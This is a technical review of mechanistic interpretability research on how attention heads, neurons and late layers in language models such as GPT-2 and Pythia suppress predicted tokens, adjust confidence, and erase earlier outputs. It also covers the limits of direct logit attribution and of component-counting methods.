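Heads that lower already-predicted tokens can suppress the answer in one model and a rival in another, depending on which names already have high scores. In GPT-2 small, they mainly lower Mary, the answer that the name movers have just promoted. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that these heads help with the task in Pythia, an open family of models. Both names have high scores by the time the heads act, and the heads lower John, the name that occurs more often.

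Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and suppressing heads emerge in the same part of training, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in most models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that the models temporarily prefer the wrong name during this period. They measured accuracy as how often Mary's logit exceeds John's, so guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy started near that level, fell to about 30 percent and then rose to almost 100. Each training step covers 2.1 million tokens, so accuracy was lowest after about 4 billion tokens (step 2,000) for the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and after about 2 billion (step 1,000) for the model with 1 billion parameters.

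The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the 160M model, which differed in their random seed, data order or starting weights. The model was still improving on ordinary text, where its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Even at the low point, when the 160M model favored the wrong name, it gave John a probability of only 2.4 percent and Mary 1.2 percent, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99 percent of prompts.

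Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to heads that copy John. They selected heads whose removal helped on one set of prompts, then tested them on other prompts by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M and 0.38 in the 1B. The gains in the two larger models are smaller than their average deficits of 0.70 and 0.54, so other components probably contribute to the dip there.

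To check that the heads copy a name and don't merely react to repetition, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads read at the first John with information from a prompt that had the other name there. In the 160M model, the heads' output followed the name they were reading, with John's logit falling by 2.0 and the other name's rising by 2.3.

To study suppression, the researchers took each finished model and replaced the output of each attention head with its average, one head at a time. They selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most, then traced it back through the earlier checkpoints.

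| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Attention to second John, at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to second John, after training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Direct projection on John, at the low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Direct projection on John, after training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Change in final logit difference when the head is replaced | −2.66 | −1.76 | −1.59 |

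The direct projection measures the head's effect on John's logit in the same way as direct logit attribution. When accuracy was lowest, all three heads attended little to the second John and had almost no direct negative effect on his logit. In the 160M model, attention rose to 0.849 and the projection reached −1.34 within a thousand steps, as accuracy recovered. The finished models don't depend entirely on these heads. With the head replaced, the smallest, middle and largest models still scored the right name above the repeated one on 78, 90 and 99 percent of prompts, respectively.

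These heads eliminate John more directly than the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small do, because their own output lowers his logit. They may also work by changing the queries of later heads, and so where those heads attend. Several layers follow each of these heads, and the replacement figures are total effects, which would include any such influence.

The attention and projection figures show only that the suppressing heads became active as accuracy recovered. A stronger test was to copy a head's parameters from the finished model into the same head of the early model, keeping all other parameters unchanged.

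| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After copying in the finished head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the gap to the finished model closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Share closed by copying in eight random heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

A single head was enough to reverse the average preference in every model. Multiplying the early head's own output by sixteen was not enough, and it left accuracy in the 160M model at only 36 percent, so the head had to learn a different computation. In the 410M model, adding eight finished heads that write the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9 to 88.1 percent. The mature behaviour therefore combines lowering John with raising Mary.

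Dahiya and Blondin looked for similar patterns in two separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. In both, the head that later did the suppressing had almost no effect at an early checkpoint but mattered at the end of training. It was a different head in each copy, so the order of development was more consistent than its location.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a factual recall task, the prompt stated the capitals of two countries and then asked for the first one again, so the more recent capital competed with the right one. During training, accuracy fell from 57 percent to 8 percent, then rose to 92 percent. Replacing the head that suppresses the competing answer had almost no effect during the dip, but in the finished model it reduced the logit difference of 1.97 by 1.33. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether copying heads caused this dip.

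Subject-verb agreement showed no such pattern. The agreement prompts put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys near the cabinet". Replacing the model's state at that noun with the state from a matched prompt changed the score by +0.020 early in training and +0.022 at the end. On the naming task, the same kind of replacement at the second John helped the 160M model early on (+0.95) and harmed it later (−4.12). This kind of test therefore does not produce the reversal on every task.

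Researchers don't know why copying comes first. One of McDougall and colleagues' theories is that negative heads form to restrain naive copying by earlier parts of the model, and they suggested testing this by examining checkpoints. The order in Pythia fits the theory but doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin note that the order might instead come from the training data.

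Their own small experiments show that the training data affect whether accuracy dips. They trained two-layer models on sequences of three symbols, where the usual rule was to repeat the last symbol and a rare exception required the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the exception before learning it. In larger models trained on ordinary text mixed with naming sentences, accuracy dipped and recovered when these sentences made up 5 or 15 percent of the training sequences, but did not dip at 30 percent.

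## 2023: Attention heads that lower what the model is about to copy

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name when the model has to choose between Mary and John. Training would probably not preserve a head that only made predictions worse, so McDougall and colleagues studied what this one does on ordinary text. They found that it mainly lowers the scores of tokens that earlier layers already predict and that appear earlier in the text, and they called this copy suppression.

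Their example is the saying "All's fair in love and war". Once GPT-2 small has read "All's fair in love and", the process has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" again and write this prediction into the residual stream.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from the stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that position.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

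Without the head, the model continues with a second "love". The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" as the top prediction even though none of the three steps involves "war".

The same steps explain the head's behaviour on the naming task. The name movers predict Mary, and head 10.7 attends to her name earlier in the sentence and lowers the model's prediction of it. But here the copied token is the right answer.

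McDougall and colleagues checked how common this is in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if the same token was among the ten the model rated most likely just before the head, the two the head attended to most, and the ten the head lowered most. Eighty percent of the sample qualified. In one case, the text began "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the head lowered "Adobe" where the correct next word was "passwords".

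### Evidence in the weights

A sample of strong effects could give a misleading picture of the head, so McDougall and colleagues also used its weights to test every token in the vocabulary. They calculated what the output-value part would write if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70 percent of the 50,257 tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would lower most. In real text, they looked at positions that received more than 10 percent of the head's attention, and the token there was among the ten most lowered in 78.24 percent of cases.

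The exceptions are largely function words, such as "of", "the" and "that". This makes sense if the head's role is to correct indiscriminate copying. A rare word is more likely to appear again once it has appeared, but seeing "the" does little to predict when the next "the" will come. The exceptions could also have other explanations, because function words have smaller unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small.

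The head also lowers variants of the word it attends to. In 42 percent of the cases from real text, the source token was among the ten most lowered, but another token fell further. In 90 percent of these, the other token was another form of the same word, such as a plural, a different verb form or a capitalized version. When it attended to "prisons", for example, the head lowered "prison" most.

For the query-key part, the researchers built a query from the unembedding vector of a single token, as if the stream contained only a prediction of that token. When they compared this query with the keys for the whole vocabulary, the matching token got the highest attention score for 95.72 percent of tokens. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that simply matched identical tokens might also produce this result. But when they built the query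 from the model's representation of an input token, the match was much weaker. The head therefore matches keys to the token the model is predicting more than to the one it has just read.

### What the figure of 76.9 percent measures

Neither test shows how much of the head's effect on real text comes from copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues used two restrictions to remove everything else the head does. The first allows each position's contribution to the head's output only to lower the score of the token at that position, so attending to "love" can lower "love" and words whose vectors resemble it, but can't raise "war". For the second, they kept only the contributions from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at each point in the text, and replaced the other contributions with averages.

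They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P is the intact model's distribution and Q is the altered model's. The score is

share explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL with the head's output replaced by its mean)

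If replacing the head's output with its mean shifted the predictions by an average of 0.100, a score of 76.9 percent would mean that using the restricted head instead shifted them by an average of 0.0231. The score covers the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss. Predictions that the head changes a lot count more in the average, so the score isn't the percentage of the head's actions that are copy suppression.

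The result depends on what the test keeps and how it measures the difference:

| Test | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Limit on positions only | 95.2% |
| Limit on output only | 81.1% |
| Both limits | 76.9% |
| Both limits, on the 1 percent of predictions the head changed most | 88.1% |
| Both limits, measured by average change in loss | 82% |
| Both limits, measured by average size of the change in loss | 45% |
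| Attention recalculated from the predicted tokens alone, no limit on output | 25% |
| The same, allowing for related words and adjusting each token's score | 61% |

The two loss figures differ because increases and decreases cancel in the first but not in the second. Loss can also change substantially when KL divergence is small. If the head doubles the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.002, the loss falls by 0.69, but the overall distribution barely changes.

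Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9 percent, but many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50 percent on versions of the test. The test is therefore better at showing that copy suppression can account for this head's behavior than at identifying which heads do it.

### When the head attends

The account least explains how strongly the head acts. The 76.9 percent test keeps the head's actual attention weights at the positions it allows, so it doesn't explain their size. When the researchers recalculated attention using only the strength of each token's prediction in the stream, the share explained fell to 25 percent. They raised it to 61 percent by including related words and fitting two numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

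Even the improved version changed the predictions substantially in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the test fails to detect copy suppression of names in these cases, which would mean the head has no second role there.

Some of the missing information is in the query. On the naming task, the name movers' output points partly along Mary's unembedding vector and partly in other directions. The other directions contribute slightly more to head 10.7's attention to Mary, and researchers don't know what they represent. The simple description, that the head detects a predicted token and attends to its earlier occurrence, is therefore incomplete even on the task where researchers have studied the head most.

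### Why lowering the right answer can reduce the loss

On the naming task the repeated token is always the one to avoid and Mary is always correct, so any head that lowers Mary looks harmful. In ordinary text, the token that earlier layers want to copy is often wrong. A short calculation shows when lowering it helps. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the copied token without the head, *f* how often that token really comes next in similar contexts, and *d* the amount by which the head lowers its logit. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so

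change in average loss = f × d + ln(1 − p + p × exp(−d))

Suppose the model gives the copied token a probability *p* of 0.6 before the head lowers its logit by *d* = 1. If the token comes next 30 percent of the time (*f* = 0.3), the head reduces the average loss by 0.18. If it comes next 60 percent of the time, the model's estimate was already accurate and the head increases the loss by 0.12. If it always comes next, as on the naming task, the increase is 0.52. A small reduction in the logit helps whenever *p* is greater than *f*, that is, when the model overestimates the copied token.

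Head 10.7 reduces the loss on average, but it increases the loss on almost as many predictions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers also have harmful direct effects on more than a quarter of predictions. A negative contribution on one prompt, or on a task where copying is always right, is therefore poor evidence that a head is useless to the model.

The calculation also suggests that lowering overestimated tokens improves the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues found that most attention heads make GPT-2 small's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while head 10.7 does the opposite. Heads 11.10 and 8.10 have the same effect as 10.7, but more weakly.

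These measurements describe what the head does in the trained model, but it may have formed for a different reason. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories. Negative heads may form to limit overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues had guessed, or to correct naive copying by earlier heads. The third theory is that using one matrix for both input and output biases a model towards repeating the current token, and negative heads form to offset that bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

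The training experiments on Pythia fit the naive-copying theory better than the overconfidence theory, because the 160M model gave the wrong name a probability far below 1 before its suppressing head developed. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once a model can make the repeated candidate available. But naming prompts are a tiny and unusual sample of a model's training data.

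### Late neurons that lower whole groups of tokens

If calibration is generally needed, other late components should contribute to it too. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* had described MLP layers mainly as promoting tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) revised this account for the last layers. It distinguishes prediction neurons, which make a group of related tokens more likely, from suppression neurons, which make such a group less likely. In five separately trained copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end of the network. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

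Surprisingly, a suppression neuron that lowers the probability of years, such as "1970", is far more active when the next token really is a year. The study's explanation is that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that suppression neurons and prediction neurons, which raise the probability of years in the same contexts, together give a better estimate than either group would alone. If so, a suppression neuron's activity is evidence for the tokens it lowers, and it would be a mistake to read its negative contribution as evidence against them. The explanation is plausible, but it is based only on when the neurons fire and on the presence of both kinds for the same tokens. Removing the neurons and measuring calibration would test it more directly.

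### Neurons that change confidence without changing the ranking

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how such neurons work. These neurons are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

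The explanation depends on the normalisation scale *s*, which divides every logit and grows with the size of the residual stream. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions almost to zero. A neuron that writes along these directions makes the stream larger without favouring any token, which increases *s* and shrinks every logit.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles *s*, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the model is less confident. The logit difference between the first two tokens has halved, although the neuron wrote almost nothing towards either of them. Direct logit attribution treats *s* as fixed, so it attributes almost none of the change to the neuron.

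Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, once with *s* free to change and once with *s* held constant. In GPT-2 small, the two versions had similar effects on the loss for 100 random neurons but substantially different effects for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, holding *s* constant removed most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

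They also found neurons that adjust confidence by shifting the model's predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies. One of these, in Pythia 410M, makes the model less confident by lowering the probability of common words and raising that of rare ones. This works because the model tends to predict common words more often than their frequency warrants. Here too, whether a neuron raises or lowers a word's probability is a poor guide to the neuron's purpose.

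One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small is closely linked to copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text and then repeated them, so the model could predict the second half by copying the first. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second half at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation dropped when they disabled three induction heads, two of which belong to the naming circuit.

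On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The calculation for head 10.7 shows the same trade-off, but the head lowers a particular token's score, while the neuron flattens the whole distribution.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying when the text contradicts what a model has learned. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then began the same sentence again. They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages and recorded whether the answer changed.

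| Original answer | Switched to the copied answer, entropy neurons replaced | Switched to the copied answer, random neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|
| From learned knowledge | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither learned nor copied | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The neurons had more effect than 99 percent of random sets, but the effect was small. Replacing them almost never made the model switch from an answer it had learned, and most of the effect was on answers that came from neither the text nor the model's knowledge. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the neurons also stood out less from random sets. The experiment supports the claim that these neurons weakly influence copying, but gives little reason to think that they determine which of the two sources the model uses.

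### Damping in the final layer

Whole layers can reduce confidence too. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tracked the probability of the right city through the layers of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The probability rose in the later layers, then fell sharply before the output.

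Lv and colleagues traced the fall in the city's probability in the last layer to two causes. Most of the layer's attention heads attend to the first position and write common tokens such as "and" and "a", which takes probability away from the city. The MLP then moves the residual stream away from the answer and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. When they blocked the first effect and subtracted the second, the city's average probability rose from 5.53 to 25.93 percent.

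They interpret this as a universal defence against overconfidence, since it appeared in every model and task they tried. But they counted only the right city as correct, so any damping on these prompts looks like suppression of the truth. In real text, the sentence could reasonably continue with "a" or "not". The fall was smaller when the prompt included worked examples, which make it clearer that a city should come next. Some of the damping may therefore reflect justified uncertainty about what kind of word follows. The increase to 25.93 percent doesn't show that the intact model was overconfident or underconfident.

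The calibration account also explains less about models after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain why confidence changes. Because the comparison covered weights, the neurons may still fire differently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the late layers of post-trained models often increase confidence in wrong answers. Extreme gaps between the top two logits appeared in 97 cases in base models, but in 1,366 confident factual errors in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B. Late damping is therefore a tendency found mainly in models trained only to predict text, and later training can outweigh it.

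### How far one head's description generalises

Head 10.7 is one head in a small model from 2019. McDougall and colleagues changed the subject of their paper's title from "an attention head" to "a motif in language model attention heads" when they published it in 2024, but there is less evidence for the broader claim. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most clearly in the query-key test were among the three that most oppose the right name on the naming task. In several models, including GPT-2 small, heads that lower the right name also tend to lower the correct continuation of repeated random tokens, but the researchers did not work out the mechanism in the other models.

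*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines all 144 heads in GPT-2 small using the ten learned features most closely tied to each. It warns that a head with several roles can appear to have only one if that role dominates those ten features. The 80 percent figure for head 10.7 has a similar weakness because it comes from the head's strongest effects. The 76.9 percent figure is less prone to this problem because it averages over ordinary text.

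In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining attention heads and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. They found that what a head does across all kinds of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". An earlier study had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text, but this head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. These behaviours seem unrelated, so a description based on line width would leave out most of what the head does.

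Another head copies content that the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogue and when classifying sentiment. It had seemed to select the answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. This is closer to the history of head 10.7, where lowering the right name's score turned out to be one case of a more general process. McDougall and colleagues could calculate how much their description of head 10.7 left out, but Luger and colleagues have no description of the answer-selection head precise enough to test on every example.

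A third head shows that a clear result on a controlled task can describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that did not belong. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98 percent of the time. They call this same-set suppression, but the head suppresses its own attention to matching items, and they do not claim that it lowers any logit. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

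Head 10.7 depends on context in a similar way. McDougall and colleagues took cases where the head was most useful and reduced its keys to the part that identifies the token at each position. Its attention to the two most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The head therefore attends to an earlier word partly because of information that other components have added there, so describing it only as matching tokens is incomplete.

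## From 2023: Later layers erase earlier ones, and direct readouts miss it

Direct logit attribution gives head 10.7 a negative score when the head lowers the logit of a token the model was about to predict. It can also give a component a negative score for erasing information that an earlier layer wrote for temporary use. The residual stream has limited room because each layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components free up room by removing what later layers no longer need.

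Direct logit attribution doesn't account for this, because it projects each component's output onto the logits as if nothing later acted on it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a small transformer, described in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. In what they call erasure, one component writes a vector to the stream, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative.

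### One head writes and six heads erase

The model, GELU-4L, has four layers of eight attention heads and a stream 512 numbers wide. To track how much of a component's output survives, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

Here b is the component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is. For b = (2, 0) and a = (1, 5), the ratio is 2/4, so half of b remains. The vector a can also be a second component's output, and a negative ratio then means that the second component writes in the opposite direction along b.

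Head 0.2 was the clearest case on 300 samples of training text. The median ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed near 1 through the next layer, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of it. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so they sometimes removed more than head 0.2 had written.

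The six heads might have written this way regardless of head 0.2's output. To check, the researchers subtracted that output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, leaving their attention weights unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading what head 0.2 wrote.

Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "bottom", and later heads erase 1.8 of it. Direct attribution gives the correct total of 0.2, but it shows one strong promoter of "bottom" and several suppressors, even though these heads may have nothing to do with choosing that word.

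The real contributions followed this pattern. Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples and measured how much the heads contributed to their logit difference. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading head 0.2. Head 0.2's contributions and those of the erasing heads correlated at −0.70. For each logit that head 0.2 appeared to add, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average. This is less than the 90.7 percent above, but the 90.7 percent measures removal along head 0.2's whole output, while the 0.61 measures removal along the directions that separate particular pairs of tokens.

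### Credit that doesn't depend on the prompt

The researchers then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with head 0.2's output. For each of four such tokens, they wrote a prompt that made the token the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
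| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

Direct attribution gave head 0.2 substantial credit on these prompts, but the head's measured contribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with 300 unrelated passages. If the head had used the cupboard sentence to predict "bottom", it should have lost that credit. The same replacement greatly changed the contribution of the head with the highest score on each prompt.

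So head 0.2 doesn't use the prompt to prefer "bottom" to "top". Its constant contribution could still shift the final logits, but the erasure is the evidence that it mostly doesn't. Removing the head and measuring the final logits would have tested this directly.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, using tokens chosen to expose the problem, so their case shows that erasure can make direct attribution misleading, but not how often it does. They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out, and checking the results with activation patching. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had already used patching on the much larger model Chinchilla. It patched each of the 45 components with the highest direct effects, because a component's indirect effects can cancel its direct effect or reverse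 the sign of the total. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses direct attribution to compare how much two sources of text in a prompt contribute to the next token's logit.

### Cancellation subspaces

Head 0.2 and its erasers mostly cancel along one direction in the stream. More generally, let d be a direction of length 1, so that o(c) · d is the amount component c writes along it. The writes cancel if their sum is small compared with their total size:

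|sum over c of o(c) · d| / sum over c of |o(c) · d| is close to 0

A cancellation subspace is a set of such directions. Along the direction of head 0.2's output, that head writes 1 and the six erasing heads together write about −0.91. For these seven heads alone, the ratio is 0.09/1.91, or about 0.05.

When a token's unembedding vector lies partly in a cancellation subspace, as it does for "bottom", components that write there get large positive and negative scores for that token. The scores nearly cancel, so the total is still right, but a single score is weak evidence of why the model chose the token.

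Cancellation does not always mean erasure, because two components can write opposing amounts without either reading the other's output. Copy suppression also produces partial cancellation, along the unembedding vector of the token whose logit it lowers, which can change the word the model predicts. A cancellation subspace therefore shows where components oppose one another, but not whether they are clearing space or suppressing a candidate.

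### How many components produce a prediction

Cancellation also explains why Oskin's counts of the components behind one prediction ranged from dozens to many thousands. The study's main model, the baseline, was newly trained with GPT-2 small's architecture and has 46,080 components, counting each neuron and each of the 64 channels in every attention head.

Each component's contribution is its direct logit attribution to the predicted token minus its average attribution over the vocabulary. The net is the sum of all contributions. Oskin ranks the components and counts how many are needed to reach 90 percent of a total, which can be the net, the sum of the positive contributions, or the sum of the absolute values of all contributions.

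Suppose 150 components each make a contribution of size 0.1, 80 for the token and 70 against it. The contributions total 8 for and 7 against, which leaves a net of 1 for the token.

| Total to divide by | Size in the example | Components needed for 90% | Median in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 1 | 9 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 8 | 72 | 11,974 |
| Absolute sizes | 15 | 135 | 23,971 |

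The paper's abstract gives the opposing contributions as seven times the mass "carrying" the prediction, but its introduction gives them as seven times the net. Only the introduction can be right, because if opposition were seven times support, the components would push the predicted token far below the average token. In the example, with 8 for and 7 against, opposition is seven times the net but slightly less than support. In the main text, seven is the median across the eighteen models. The figure for the baseline is twenty, which means about 21 for and 20 against for each unit of net.

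Neither way of counting is neutral. In the example, all 80 promoters do the same thing, but dividing by the net selects 9 of them and treats the other 71 as cancelling background. Dividing by the absolute total includes large groups of components whose combined effect is close to zero. Real contributions are uneven, so the choice of the top few is less arbitrary than in the example. In five models, raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of the net increased the count by only 16 to 25 percent. Still, the net count measures how few components can add up to the result if the rest cancel, not how many took part.

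Dividing by the net is also risky when it is small. In one training run of the baseline, four attention channels wrote large, almost constant vectors at every position, and the count fell to one or two components. After Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count rose to 94.

The problem compounds when researchers trace credit back through several layers. If contributions are 8 for and 7 against at each step, dividing by the net of 1 gives the promoters 800 percent of the credit after one step and could give them 6,400 percent after two. Oskin notes that this division reduced the ranking in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) to chance, and that the paper's remedy was to set a minimum size for the denominator.

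But discarding signs would hide suppression. In the naming task, *Every Component Is a Lookup* measured how much each mention of John contributed to predicting "John" again. The second mention got less credit than the first in all five Pythia models tested, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and its credit was negative in three of them.

### Removing components and keeping them

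Being among the 53 largest contributors doesn't show that a component matters, so Oskin also intervened on the model. The necessity test cumulatively removes the largest contributors at the predicted position, one at a time, until the prediction changes. In the baseline this took a median of 13 components, while removing random sets of up to 128 changed at most 5 percent of predictions. The median excludes the 27 percent of predictions that stayed the same even after every component on the list was removed. The test also has no clean threshold, because removing more components sometimes restored the original answer after removing fewer had changed it.

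The sufficiency test keeps a set of components at the predicted position, sets all the others there to zero and recomputes the outputs of the kept components. A search adds components that the kept ones depend on until the model gives its original answer again, then removes any that aren't needed for that answer. In the baseline, the median set had 8 components. Eight random components never reproduced the answer in 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so in 7 percent. These figures exclude predictions that the model could make from the current token's embedding alone.

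Models that other groups trained gave similar results, including the original GPT-2 small.

| Model | For 90% of the net | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 34 | 2 |

Components other than these eight can also produce an answer. When Oskin started the search from a random set, the search often found a different solution, and on a fifth of predictions the two solutions shared no components. The test also covers only one position, and the model processes the rest of the text normally.

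The main difficulty for studying suppression is that setting the other components to zero removes those that promote a wrong answer, so the components that suppress it are no longer needed. The result also depends on the replacement value. Keeping only the components selected by the accounting preserved 33 percent of predictions when the rest were set to zero, but 5 percent when they were set to their average outputs and 3 percent when they were given outputs from other text.

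Oskin partly answers this objection by using a replacement closer to normal operation than zeros, a fixed linear map that predicts each layer's output from its input. With this replacement, a different search found sufficient sets with a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros. Small sufficient sets therefore don't depend on emptying the stream, but this still doesn't test whether the intact model uses suppression.

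### The case for upkeep

Oskin's main evidence that the opposing contributions are upkeep of the residual stream is that the fixed map predicts much of each layer's output. In the baseline, it predicts a median of 74 percent by length, or about 55 percent by squared length. Replacing one layer's output with the prediction left the answer unchanged in a median of 92 percent of cases.

But a fixed map can also include suppression. For example, it can perfectly describe a layer that always reduces whatever the model is predicting by a third. A high score shows that a layer treats its inputs alike, but the layer may still affect the answer.

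Constant outputs are better evidence for upkeep. About three quarters of the contributions in the baseline, both for and against, come from components' average outputs, which are the same whatever the text is. Head 0.2's steady push towards "bottom" was one of these. The share is smaller in other models, at about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models tested. The amount of cancellation also depends on the neurons' activation function. Of the twelve models from other groups, OPT had the least cancellation and is the only one that uses ReLU. A ReLU version of the baseline also had far less cancellation than the original.

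Oskin also looked for opposition aimed at particular wrong answers. In each of six models, Oskin took a hundred pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, X at one and Y at the other. Where the model predicted Y, X was a plausible candidate that lost. If the model had eliminated X, X should have faced unusually strong opposition there.

X's negative contributions were 0.86 to 0.96 times its positive ones, and the ratio for another plausible token was within 0.02 of this in every model. X's net support stayed positive in at least 95 percent of pairs, and Y won because its net support was higher. Removing the eight components that most opposed X made X the prediction in 8 to 26 percent of pairs, and Oskin concludes that the same would be true of any token. Removing eight components that promoted Y changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent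 of pairs.

This is good evidence that a few components rarely decide an ordinary prediction by writing directly against one rival. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of suppression. Eight channels are only an eighth of one attention head in GPT-2 small, so the test could miss a group of heads that each contribute a little. It can't detect heads that suppress by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads do. It could also miss a head that lowers every plausible candidate, because that head would lower the comparison token as much as X.

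### The case for computation

Research on suppressing heads treats some of the opposition as part of how the model reaches its answer. A strong example is the "brake" heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B, which suppress the most recent label. The heads that collect matching labels favour recent examples, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and last examples in the prompt. Replacing the outputs of 24 brake heads with averages raised the correct label's average lead by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but it also left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The brake heads therefore reduce confidence in the right answer on average, but make the answer depend less on the order of the examples.

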